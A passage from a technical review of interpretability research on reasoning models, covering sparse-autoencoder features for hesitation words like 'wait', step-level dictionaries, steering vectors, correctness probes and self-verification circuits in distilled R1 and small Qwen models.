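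The graph doesn't completely rule out doubt. If the base model already represented uncertainty and the new features took that representation as input, the graph would show only links from the text to the hesitation features. The small contribution from "70" is evidence that the model wasn't checking that particular answer, but it is less clear evidence against general doubt about the preceding reasoning.

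### Removing the hesitation features

For the intervention, Hu and colleagues defined both groups by rule. The 4,812 hesitation output features each have "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promote most. The 811 template features each have at least 80% of their strongest examples at one fixed position in the formatting. Together, the two groups make up 2.4% of the adapter. The researchers removed these features from the full adapter and, separately, added only these features to the hybrid model.

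| Adapter features in the model | "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All | 5.5 |
| All except hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| All except both groups | 0.5 |
| Template features only | 0.2 |
| Hesitation output features only | 1.5 |
| Both groups only | 8.2 |

Together, the two groups have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Perhaps the template features mark the text early as a reasoning trace, and the output features respond to that mark much later. This would fit the earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that a single "Okay" at the start of a response makes "wait" far more frequent.

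The experiment satisfies tests 1 and 2 for hesitation words. Removing the features lowers the count of these words and adding the features raises it, while removing or adding even 50,000 random features has a smaller effect. Hu and colleagues note that the fall is unsurprising, because they chose most of the features for promoting these words. Removing both groups of features also shortened the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500, and from 7,200 to 3,200 on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems.

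Accuracy stayed the same on AMC23, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics benchmarks, it fell from 26% to 20%. The model gave ten responses to each of 30 problems, so this is 18 fewer correct responses out of 300. If the responses were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 points, so the drop is probably not all chance. We would expect a loss mainly on hard problems under test 5 if hesitation sometimes leads the model to catch a mistake.

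Test 3 is unresolved because the researchers counted only the word "wait". The shortened responses might contain as many changes of approach per thousand tokens, but not introduced by a cue word. The accuracy results are consistent with that, but also with the simpler explanation that most of the reconsidering was unnecessary. Labelling the shortened responses for backtracking would distinguish these explanations.

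Removing the features also lowers accuracy much less than banning reasoning words did in Galichin and colleagues' experiment on the distilled Llama. The comparison is rough because the models and the banned words differ. One plausible reason is that a ban forces the model to write something else when it was about to write "Wait", whereas removing the features changes what it was about to write.

All these figures come from the copy with adapters. To test the original distilled Qwen, Hu and colleagues subtracted the selected features from it. At full strength, this made the text incoherent. At half strength, it shortened responses, as it had in the copy, but reduced accuracy slightly more.

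### What the base model already contained

Galichin and colleagues find almost none of their features in base Llama. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, however, uses a vector from base Llama to make the distilled Llama backtrack. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things.

Part of the gap comes from the threshold. The base-derived backtracking vector has a cosine of about 0.74 with the distilled model's, so it would barely count as present under the 0.7 rule. At 0.69 it would count as absent, though it might steer the model equally well. A difference of means can also combine many SAE features, so a direction may exist in the base model without resembling any single feature.

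The need for reasoning text can explain the zero on general text but not the 4%, because the base model read R1's traces at the stage that produced the 4%. Even for the zero, the reason may be fairly trivial. Ma and colleagues could activate many such features by inserting a few typical tokens into ordinary passages, so a feature that seems to need reasoning may only need words that general text rarely contains.

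The most convincing explanation is that the two experiments covered different stages of the same process. The backtracking vector works best around layer 10 and doesn't directly promote "wait". The 46 features come from layer 19, and Galichin and colleagues kept them partly because they promote words related to reasoning. The vector could therefore be an input that the base model already had, while the features belong to the response that training added. In the Qwen pair, the new hesitation features have a similar relationship to the base model's computation, and Hu and colleagues interpret their graphs as support for the repurposing account. Jake Ward worked on both papers, so the support isn't fully independent.

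One could test this explanation by adding the base-derived vector at layer 10 of the distilled Llama and recording the 46 features at layer 19. If the features became more active before the model wrote "Wait", and suppressing them blocked the vector's effect, the vector and the features would be part of the same mechanism.

The inputs have probably changed somewhat too. When Hu and colleagues recalculated their features from each model's own activations, the results agreed with the adapter much better for the reasoning model than for the base model. The comparison covers all adapter features, so it doesn't show how much the inputs to hesitation changed.

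Both pairs consist of a base model and a distilled one, which may exaggerate how many of the new mechanisms concern particular words. A model trained to imitate R1 has to reproduce its habit of writing "Wait" even when there is no reason to reconsider, and the "Wait" after a correct answer of 70 looks like that habit. In a model that learnt to write "Wait" through reinforcement learning, the same kind of graph might show a larger contribution from the answer.

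## Dictionaries trained on whole sentences and reasoning steps

Most of the features discussed so far describe single tokens, and they often activate on particular words. But a check or a change of approach usually takes a sentence or more, so some researchers have trained dictionaries on one activation per sentence or reasoning step. Venhoff and colleagues use such a dictionary in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* to help decide when to steer a base model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use one in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* to make a distilled R1 model reflect and backtrack either more or less often. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use one in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* to predict whether a step is correct.

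None of the three clearly avoids the wording problem. Zhang and colleagues' steering results are the most relevant to backtracking, but their method can change little except the first word of each step.

| Work | One activation per | Features | R1-family models | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | sentence | 5–50 | distilled Llama-8B, Qwen-1.5B, 14B and 32B | named after training |
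| Zhang and colleagues | step | 2,048 | distilled Qwen-1.5B | chosen in advance |
| Yang and colleagues | step | 896 or 2,048 | distilled Qwen-32B, outputs only; R1, as a judge | properties chosen in advance, features labelled after training |

### Sorting sentences into a few categories

Venhoff and colleagues collected about 430,000 sentences from traces that reasoning models wrote on 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. For each sentence $s$, they averaged the activations at one layer over its tokens:

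$$\bar a_s = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t \in s} a(t).$$

They then trained a k-sparse autoencoder on these averages, with $k$ = 3 and only 5 to 50 features. The activations have far more dimensions than that (1,536 in the distilled Qwen-1.5B), so the SAE has to group sentences by their largest differences. Each feature becomes a category, and each sentence belongs to at most three.

The researchers named the categories after training, whereas they had fixed the labels for their earlier steering vectors beforehand. OpenAI's o4-mini read 100 of the sentences that activate a feature most strongly and 100 random sentences from the same category, then wrote a title and a description. GPT-4.1-mini scored each set of categories in three ways:

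- **Consistency:** how accurately it can sort sentences into and out of a category using only the description.
- **Completeness:** how well sentences fit the category the SAE assigned them, from 0 to 10.
- **Independence:** the share of pairs of categories that it considers more different than alike.

The average of these scores guided the choice of layer and dictionary size, and 10 to 20 categories were usually enough. People agreed only moderately with the judge, with agreement coefficients of about 0.5. But when a person named 15 categories from the sentences alone, 14 of the names fully or partly matched o4-mini's.

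All four distilled R1 models have at least one category related to doubt or checking:

| Distilled model | Layer | Category | Strongest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 4 | Reevaluation signals | "Wait, but wait." |
| Qwen-1.5B | 4 | Validating reasoning steps | "That seems right." |
| Llama-8B | 6 | Self-checking | "Wait, hold on, is that correct?" |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | Metacognitive markers | "Hmm, I'm a bit rusty on this…" |
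| Qwen-32B | 27 | Verifying intermediate results | "Hmm, that seems correct." |

Self-verification therefore emerges as its own category in most of these models without being specified in advance, but backtracking does not. In the Llama model, sentences that begin with "Alternatively" fall under "Listing additional considerations", along with those that begin with "I should also consider". Backtracking may be too rare to get a separate category. With 15 categories, the average category covers about 7% of sentences, whereas GPT-4o labelled only 4% of the distilled models' sentences as backtracking.

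Averaging over a sentence should dilute a cue word, since "Wait" is only one token in twenty or so, but the strongest examples above contain little besides cue words. Two of the taxonomies also come from very early layers, where activations still mostly reflect individual tokens. At layer 4 or 6, a sentence's average activation may be little more than a list of its words.

The scoring doesn't rule this out. The researchers prompt o4-mini to mention specific words and phrases common in the examples, so the description of "Self-checking" lists "Wait", "Hold on" and "Let me double-check". GPT-4.1-mini could then sort sentences correctly by looking for those words, even though the researchers instruct it to focus on what a sentence does. A better test would be to reword the sentences without their cue words, run them through the model again and see whether they stay in the same category.

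The evidence that the categories are stable is also hard to interpret. When the researchers retrained one dictionary with five random seeds, 93% of the features in one run matched a feature in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7. But they also report that features within the same dictionary often had cosine similarities near 1. If that was true of this dictionary, a feature could match many others about equally well, and the 93% match rate would be weak evidence of stability.

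### Steering a base model when the reasoning model would change step

These categories are mainly used in a hybrid of two models, in which the base model writes the solution and the reasoning model processes the same text. At each token, the SAE finds the most active category in the reasoning model's activations, and the experimenter adds a vector for that category to the base model's activations. The reasoning model thus determines what kind of step the base model writes next.

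Venhoff and colleagues trained the steering vectors separately instead of using the SAE's own directions. They trained them so that adding them about 37% of the way through the base model's layers would make the reasoning model's text more likely. In the paper's 2026 revision, they trained only at positions where the base model's most likely next token differed from the one the reasoning model had written. For example, if the base model would continue with "So" where the reasoning model had written "Wait", training changes the vector to make "Wait" more likely. A vector trained this way can represent a kind of reasoning, but it can also just make the reasoning model's vocabulary more likely.

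The measure of success is the share of the gap in accuracy between the two models that the hybrid recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}.$$

In the revised version, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap for Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family of Qwen models that learnt to reason through reinforcement learning. For the distilled R1 models it recovered only about 11%. The hybrid steered more tokens with the distilled models (12 to 24%) than with Open-Reasoner-Zero (5 to 12%), so too little steering can't explain the lower recovery.

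The first version, from October 2025, reports its best result with Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B on MATH-500. It also compares the full method with three weaker ones. All of them include a bias vector, which the researchers trained on random pieces of reasoning traces to capture general traits such as writing in the first person.

| Added to the base model | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
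| Nothing | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector alone | 76.8% | 58% |
| Bias vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias vector and category vectors, categories picked at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Bias vector and category vectors, categories picked by the reasoning model | 84.4% | 91% |

Choosing the right category at the right moment adds 6.6 points over choosing at random. On 500 problems, that difference is probably not due to chance, so it supports the claim that timing matters. But the bias vector alone accounts for 13.4 of the 21 points gained, and it involves no categories or timing. The comparison with random vectors is weaker than it looks, because those vectors had length 1 and the paper doesn't state whether the trained ones did. The random vectors may have had no effect just because they were short.

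The reasoning model may also have helped with the content of the solution. In the October version, the hybrid tried several steering strengths and kept the token that the reasoning model found most likely. If the reasoning model chose among eight candidates at 100 places in a solution, its choices could convey up to 3 × 100 = 300 bits, and ten bits are enough to specify a three-digit answer. Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors can't hold enough information to solve hundreds of different problems, but they don't count the information added by these choices. A good control would let the reasoning model choose among several candidate tokens from the unsteered base model. The revised version sets the strength with a small trained network, which should reduce the problem.

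The hybrid provides little evidence about backtracking. With the distilled Llama on MATH-500, 60% of the steering came from three categories, one for restating the question and two for calculation. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models, where the hybrid works best, have no category for backtracking or for sentences like "Wait, is that correct?"

One published example does contain self-verification. The task is to find the largest possible value of $|a| + |b| + |c|$ when $|ax^2 + bx + c| \le 1$ for all $x$ from 0 to 1. The hybrid first gets 1, writes that this seems too low, tries $a = 8$, $b = -8$ and $c = 1$, and gives the correct answer, 17. The unsteered base model gets the problem wrong. But the six categories that triggered steering in this solution cover calculating, planning and proposing answers, not checking. Steering may have brought the base model to a point where it checked its result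 unprompted. That would fit the paper's main claim, but it wouldn't show that a checking vector works.

### Directions from the breaks between steps

Zhang and colleagues steered reflection and backtracking directly. They had the distilled Qwen-1.5B solve 500 problems from the MATH training set, split its traces into steps at the line breaks, and trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the activations at those breaks. They also extended the analysis to Qwen3-8B.

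The researchers trained the SAE without supervision but used labels to choose its features, so their description of the method as unsupervised is only partly accurate. They chose two behaviours in advance, reflection (re-examining earlier steps) and backtracking (switching to a new approach), and used GPT-5 to label each step as one of these or as other. They then identified the features most active on each label, dropped those that responded strongly to more than one behaviour, and averaged the remaining reflection features into a single direction.

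The paper includes a theorem that an SAE can recover the true behaviour directions, up to their order and length. The theorem assumes that each activation is a sparse combination of such directions, but this is one of the things the experiments would have to establish. On a two-dimensional map of the dictionary, reflection and backtracking features form separate clusters, but these are much less distinct from each other than from the features for other steps, as the high cosine similarity between the hand-labelled vectors for uncertainty and backtracking would suggest.

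Instead of adding a fixed vector, the researchers rescale whatever component the activation already has along the direction $w$, which has length 1:

$$h' = h + \beta\, w\,(w^\top h).$$

This removes the component along $w$ when $\beta$ = −1 and doubles it when $\beta$ = 1. For example, if $w$ = (0.6, −0.8) and $h$ = (5, 0), then $w^\top h$ = 3. Removing the component gives (3.2, 2.4), and doubling it gives (6.8, −2.4). An activation with no component along $w$ doesn't change.

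The table shows the number of reflection steps on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems:

| $\beta$ | Component along $w$ | Reflection steps |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | reversed, at half its size | 58.6 |
| −1 | removed | 73.6 |
| 0 | unchanged | 90.5 |
| 1 | doubled | 131.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 times as large | 166.9 |

The counts rise steadily with $\beta$, so the direction passes test 1 for reflection. (One formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would reverse the order of the counts, but the paper's worked example agrees with the table.) Setting $\beta$ = −1 removes the component and leaves 81% of the reflection, so most of the unsteered model's reflection doesn't depend on this direction.

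The effects carry over to other kinds of problems. On GPQA Diamond, backtracking steps rose from 11.8 to 20.3 when the researchers amplified the backtracking direction and fell to 6.5 when they suppressed it. Reflection changed proportionally less, rising from 53.2 to 62.8 with amplification and falling to 45.4 with suppression. Both behaviours also changed in the expected direction on KnowLogic, a set of logic and common-sense questions.

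These are counts per response, not shares, so longer or shorter traces could explain part of the change. The main experimental results also don't include random features or the reflection direction's effect on backtracking, so test 2 remains unresolved.

A more serious limitation is that Zhang and colleagues use features from the model's last layer and intervene only at the break between steps. No later layer can process the change, which is also true of Fang and colleagues' last-layer features. But those features could influence any token in the text. Zhang and colleagues' intervention can directly affect only the first token of each new step, and any other change must follow from that token.

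Changing the first word can still cause real reflection. In one example, the model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates and reaches (3, π/2) with two, four or six reflection steps, depending on the steering. In some of the added steps, the model re-examines the problem rather than just writing "Wait", which is evidence that the opening word strongly influences what kind of step follows. To test whether the SAE adds anything, an experimenter could directly raise or lower the scores of "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" at the same breaks and compare the number of reflection steps.

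Zhang and colleagues also looked for a direction without GPT-5's labels. They searched for the combination of features that most reduces the entropy of the next-token prediction, making the model more confident in its next token. They call the features with the highest scores confidence vectors. Steering with one of these vectors reduced reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. "Wait" and "Alternatively" became less common at the start of a step, and numbers became more common.

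Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem. Test 5 would predict a small loss if most of the reflection was unnecessary, but with only seven problems solved at baseline, the experiment could easily miss a larger effect. The reduction in reflection is also less surprising than it seems, because many different words can start a step, including "Wait", and a last-layer vector that makes the next word more predictable may just favour the most common alternatives.

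On GPQA, amplifying the "confidence" component increased reflection and suppressing it reduced reflection, the opposite of what the name suggests. One possible explanation is that the activations usually have a negative component along this direction, so amplifying it would make the model less confident and removing it would make the model more confident.

In a final experiment, the researchers combined the top three confidence vectors, fitting the weights separately for each question. This raised accuracy by up to 4.66 points and reduced the number of tokens by 13.69%. The result is promising for practical use, but because the weights differ from one question to the next, the experiment doesn't test what any single direction represents.

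### Reconstructing the text of a step

Yang and colleagues try to separate what a step adds from what the model already knew. If a step copies a number from an earlier one, its features only need to record which number to copy. Their encoder is a small language model that reads the context $C_k$ and the step $s_k$ and produces one vector, which a further layer turns into sparse strengths $z_k$. The decoder, another language model, sees the context and $z_k$ and has to write the step. For a step with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, training minimises

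$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i \mid C_k, z_k, t_{<i}) \;+\; \lambda \lVert z_k\rVert_1 .$$

The first term measures how badly the decoder predicts the step's words, and the second is a sparsity penalty. The training procedure raises $\lambda$ by 1% whenever the average penalty is above a target and lowers it by 1% otherwise. The researchers built one version from Qwen2.5-0.5B and another from Llama-3.2-1B.

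To find out what the strengths encode, they trained small classifiers on them and on features from token-level SAEs. The table gives the better of two token-level methods. A step is "logical" if it follows from its context, whether or not it is correct. Perplexity measures uncertainty, and a value of 1 means the classifier always gives the correct first word a probability of 1.

| Prediction | Simple guess | Token-level SAE | Step-level, Qwen | Step-level, Llama |
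|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step is correct, GSM8K | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Step is correct, MATH-500 | 70.7% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Step is logical, MATH-500 | 55.1% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| Perplexity of first word, MATH-500 | 75.0 | 18.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The paper reports an accuracy increase of at least 10% over always guessing the more common answer. This is a relative increase; in percentage points, the Qwen version gains only 8.1 on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems). The other gains in correctness are 10.1 points on GSM8K and 12.1 and 15.6 points on MATH-500.

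The step-level features predict correctness better than the token-level SAE's features on GSM8K but worse on MATH-500, though the Llama version is within a point of the token-level SAE on MATH-500. Their advantage is clearer for predicting whether a step is logical.

The features' largest advantage is in predicting a step's first word, but this is almost guaranteed. The features are trained to reproduce the step word for word, so predicting its first word mostly means recovering what they already encode. The method also still has the wording problem, because reproducing two steps that make the same check in different words requires different features.

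Yang and colleagues infer that language models have at least partial information about whether a step is correct before they write it. The experiment doesn't support this, because the encoder takes the finished step as input. The encoder is also a separately trained copy of a small model, so its features describe the text and not the activations of the model that wrote it.

The researchers also tested whether the features leave out the background of a problem. They encoded a step in one context, decoded it in another, and had three LLM judges, including R1, rate how little the output repeated the original background. The scores were between 4.9 and 5 out of 5. However, the researchers told the judges to give incoherent text a high score as long as it didn't repeat the background, so a decoder that ignored the features might score just as well.

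The only other R1-family model in the experiments is the distilled Qwen-32B, and the researchers neither read nor steer its activations. They use the correctness classifier to weight votes among 16 of its answers to each problem. This raises accuracy on AIME 2024 from 86.7% with an ordinary majority vote to 90.0%, a gain of one problem, and makes no difference on AIME 2025 or MATH-500.

Backtracking is probably also rare in the training text, which consists of worked mathematical solutions and programming examples rather than traces by reasoning models. Training the same kind of dictionary on R1's traces would test the idea better. If one feature were active whenever R1 dropped an approach, whether or not it wrote "Wait", an experimenter could look for the corresponding direction in R1's own activations and steer with it.

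## Internal signals that an answer is correct and circuits that check it

In the distilled R1 models, a simple classifier can predict from the activations whether an answer the model has just written is correct, though it may partly be detecting how hard the problem is. But the model may not use this information when it checks its work. The clearest evidence of a checking mechanism comes from *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small model on one arithmetic task. Switching off three attention heads made that model reject correct answers. In a distilled R1 model, producing a similar effect required switching off hundreds of heads, and the model usually corrected itself afterwards.

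### Predicting whether an answer is right

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025; a different team from the Zhang and colleagues of the previous section) studied five distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B. They split each trace into chunks, starting a new one wherever a paragraph contained a cue such as "wait", "alternatively" or "verify". Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted each chunk's answer, if it had one, and compared it with the true answer. They merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one.

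They then took the last layer's activation $e$ at the final token of each chunk and trained a classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the answer was correct. In 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the probe they selected was linear:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top e + b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Such a probe depends only on how far the activation lies along the direction $w$, so an experimenter could also steer with $w$. Zhang and colleagues did not.

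For the distilled Llama-8B on the MATH dataset, the probe's AUC was 0.84, where guessing would give 0.5. Its 80% accuracy is less impressive, because its precision and recall imply that about 70% of the answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have scored about 70%. On AIME, its accuracy was 85%, lower than the score of about 88% from always predicting "incorrect".

Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration, or how well the predicted probabilities match the actual rates. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers by predicted probability and averages the gap between each group's mean prediction and its share of correct answers:

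$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{share correct}_b - \text{mean prediction}_b\big| .$$

Suppose the probe gives 100 answers a 0.9 probability of being correct and 85 are correct, and gives another 100 a probability of 0.6 and 63 are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then (0.05 + 0.03)/2 = 0.04. The paper describes its probes' errors as below 0.1, but this is true of only 18 of the 24 probes, and the largest error is 0.14.

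The table shows how the Llama-8B probes performed on other datasets. Each cell gives the AUC, with the ECE in brackets.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.80 (0.10) | 0.67 (0.07) |
| GSM8K | | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | |

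The probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH. They still rank answers fairly well on AIME, but their probabilities are poorly calibrated, so a threshold chosen on easier problems would be unreliable on AIME. The probe trained on logic questions ranks AIME answers as well as the one trained on AIME, which suggests that the datasets share some signal.

### Correct answers or easy problems

That shared signal could be difficulty. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. A probe that detects only whether a problem is hard, and nothing about the particular answer, would have an AUC of 0.78 and be perfectly calibrated.

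Problem difficulty could also explain why the probe has some success before the answer appears. Zhang and colleagues report that its accuracy is about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk and 79% at the end. The rise suggests that the probe picks up something about the answer itself.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same problem, which holds difficulty constant, using probes that predict whether a whole trace ends in a correct answer. In three of four models without reasoning training, wrong traces had clearly higher error scores than correct traces on the same problem. In the distilled Qwen-7B, the probe had an AUC of 0.85 across problems, but within problems correct traces had slightly higher error scores than wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 14 problems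 had both right and wrong traces, so this result is inconclusive.

When the probe chose among 12 Qwen2.5-3B answers to the same problem, its pick was correct 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote. On Qwen2.5-7B answers, it did slightly worse than random choice. These probes therefore seem much better at distinguishing between problems than between answers to the same problem.

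Where Zhang and colleagues read the activations may also have improved their probe's accuracy. The last layer's activation mostly encodes the next word, and their chunks end just before a cue such as "wait" or, for the final chunk, just before the model concludes. Final answers are correct more often than intermediate ones, so a probe could do better than chance by detecting that the model is about to stop. Repeating the experiment at a middle layer, without the final chunks, would show how much this matters.

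They also found that a probe did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no long-reasoning training, and suggest that training on long traces strengthens self-verification. But that probe was tested on the model's own short solutions. A fairer comparison would run the model on the distilled model's traces, as Ward and colleagues did with the base model.

### Stopping early

A probe can be useful without revealing a mechanism. Zhang and colleagues stopped the distilled Llama-8B at the first answer whose probability of being correct, as predicted by the probe, exceeded a threshold. Without early stopping, the model solved 88.6% of the MATH problems. A threshold of 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.85 reduced tokens by 24%, the figure reported in the abstract, but lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, or about two problems. Stopping after a fixed number of answers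 was clearly worse, with about 82.5% accuracy at a token budget where the probe reached 87.4%.

They infer that the model encodes whether its answer is correct but does not use this information efficiently. The token saving shows that much of the later text was unnecessary. But a model can use such a signal and still write too much, because its training may not have encouraged brevity. R1-Zero's reward, for example, depended on the answer and the format, and the distilled models learnt to imitate R1's long traces. A probe that only recognised easy problems would also save tokens, since stopping early on those is usually safe.

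### Decoding R1's answer before the trace ends

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, predicted which of four options the model would finally choose, whether or not it was correct. They studied gpt-oss-120b and the full R1, in its R1-0528 version, and compared three methods at each point in the trace:

- An attention probe gives each earlier token a learned weight, pools the activations and predicts the final choice.
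- Forced answering cuts the trace off and makes the model answer at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and reports which option the model has indicated, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the start, well before the monitor could identify the answer. On GPQA Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved together. In one MMLU trace, R1 goes through the four options three times while the probe's confidence in R1's eventual choice stays above 90%.

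The probe needs to combine many tokens to be accurate. Its average accuracy on R1's MMLU traces was 88%, while a linear probe on single tokens reached only 32%, not far above chance. The best layers are between 20 and 60, which includes layer 37, where Goodfire, the employer of most of the team, trained its SAEs for the original R1.

An answer probe may only detect the option that the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified that candidate 97% of the time, while a separate probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, close to chance. But the final answer was easier to decode than the next mention on Qwen3-8B's MMLU traces, a setting much closer to R1's, with a probe that uses the whole preceding text. Forced answering also supports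 the R1 result, because the model can give its eventual answer if interrupted.

If R1 used its confidence to decide when to check, it should reconsider more often when confidence is low. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. The probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout 215 of the 522 MMLU traces. In those traces, 2.0% of steps had one of these labels, compared with 4.5% in the rest. The rate was only about twice as high, so the abstract overstates the difference when it describes such steps as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence.

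The timing is less clear. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence as in other windows. On GPQA Diamond it did not, and in gpt-oss-120b the label tended to come before the shift. These correlations are consistent with R1 using its confidence on some questions, but hard questions could cause both low confidence and more reconsidering.

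Stopping R1 when the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens for the same relative loss. (The abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%.)

### From a readable signal to one the model uses

A probe is trained on the activations from outside, so it can find information that no later layer reads. Changing the signal and watching what the model does next is a better test. Suppose $w$ is a correctness direction of length 1, $h$ is the activation after a wrong answer and $h_c$ is the activation after a correct one. An experimenter can replace only the component along $w$:

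$$h' = h + (w^\top h_c - w^\top h)\,w .$$

With $w$ = (0.6, −0.8) and $h$ = (5, 0), the component of $h$ along $w$ is 3. Replacing it with the correct answer's component, say −2, gives $h'$ = (2, 4). If the model relies on this direction, it should now accept more of its wrong answers without checking, and the opposite swap should make it reopen more of its correct ones. The experimenter would have to intervene before the last layer and compare the result with swaps along other directions that predict difficulty equally well. The change would also have to apply to every token after the answer, because the model could otherwise recompute the signal from the text.

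Two groups have tried related interventions, but they measured the effect on accuracy. Yuan and colleagues removed or reversed an error direction in Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, which changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. That doesn't follow for self-verification, because a model that used the signal to decide when to check should check less without it, which would not raise accuracy. A signal that an answer is wrong also doesn't contain the right answer. They did not run these interventions on the distilled R1 model, so their claim that reinforcement learning doesn't close the gap is untested.

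*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steered attention heads along directions that separate correct from incorrect reasoning and found no consistent benefit on 256 problems. Steering all 22 available heads with a probe's direction improved three outcomes and worsened seven. This is more evidence that steering along such directions doesn't improve a model's reasoning, but it leaves open whether it affects how the model checks its answers.

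Hu and colleagues' attribution graph for the distilled Qwen-7B suggests that the model wrote at least one "Wait" without first assessing the answer that preceded it.

### A small model that checks sums

Lee and colleagues made the question easier by choosing a task where they could predict how a model would check its answers. In CountDown, the model has to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on this task with the R1-Zero recipe, and the model settled into a rigid style of writing one attempt after another. It labeled each attempt "(this works)" or, for a target of 28, "(not 28)", so the researchers knew exactly where each check took place.

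The check compares the result with the target but doesn't verify the arithmetic. In the paper's example, the model computes 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 instead of 6, and labels the attempt "(not 28)" without correcting the mistake.

The researchers first worked back from the output. They trained linear probes at every layer to predict whether the attempt had reached the target, and accuracy was usually above 90% after the first few layers. They then looked for the weights that write this information. In each layer, the MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

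$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j m_j(x)\,v_j ,$$

and they kept the 50 vectors per layer most similar to the probe's direction for success and the 50 most similar to its direction for failure. Many of the success vectors promote words such as "correctly" and "yes", and many of the failure vectors promote Chinese words for "failed" or "not enough". Switching off the success vectors made the model less certain, but "this" remained its most likely next word. So these vectors contribute to the verdict without fully determining it.

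The researchers also traced the mechanism forwards from the prompt. To check a CountDown attempt, the model needs the target number, which attention heads can supply by moving information from earlier tokens to the current one. Of the model's 576 heads, they found 33 that gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model had just reached it. Most were in the first 22 of the 36 layers. Switching these heads off also deactivated the success vectors, which indicates that the vectors depend on them.

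To narrow down the 33 heads, they scored each one by how strongly its output weights would activate the success vectors, then removed heads in order of score until the model failed to confirm its correct answers. Removing three heads in layer 17 was enough. On 300 problems that the model had originally solved, removing either all 33 heads or only these three made it label the correct answer as wrong almost every time and keep trying.

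The near-perfect rate for the three heads is partly a result of the method, since the researchers stopped removing heads when they reached it. Other ways of ranking the heads gave sets of 6 to 17 heads that also worked. One head in layer 17 appears in all seven published sets, so it is probably important. The researchers describe the three heads as a necessary component of a possibly larger circuit. They used random sets of heads as a control, but heads that attend to the other numbers in the prompt would have been a stricter control.

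With the heads removed, the model still gave a verdict after each attempt, but the verdict was always "not". The simplest explanation is that these heads deliver the target number, and without it the model defaults to the more common label. This is causal evidence that the model uses the comparison, which no probe could provide. It shows which information the check needs, but not where the model decides to check, because in this format it checks every time.

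Lee and colleagues also steered the model with the probe's direction in a few examples. In one, the target was 46, but the steered model reached 52 and wrote "Yes, we got it!" In another, it first accepted a wrong result and then kept searching. These examples suggest that the direction can change the model's verdict on its answer, but they include no success rates or comparison with random directions.

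### Looking for the same parts in a distilled R1 model

The researchers next gave the task to the base Qwen2.5-3B, before reinforcement learning, with five worked examples in the same format. Checking again required heads that attend to the target, but the three heads from layer 17 had a weaker effect. Reinforcement learning therefore probably concentrated a mechanism the base model already had. The backtracking results in the two Llamas suggest something similar.

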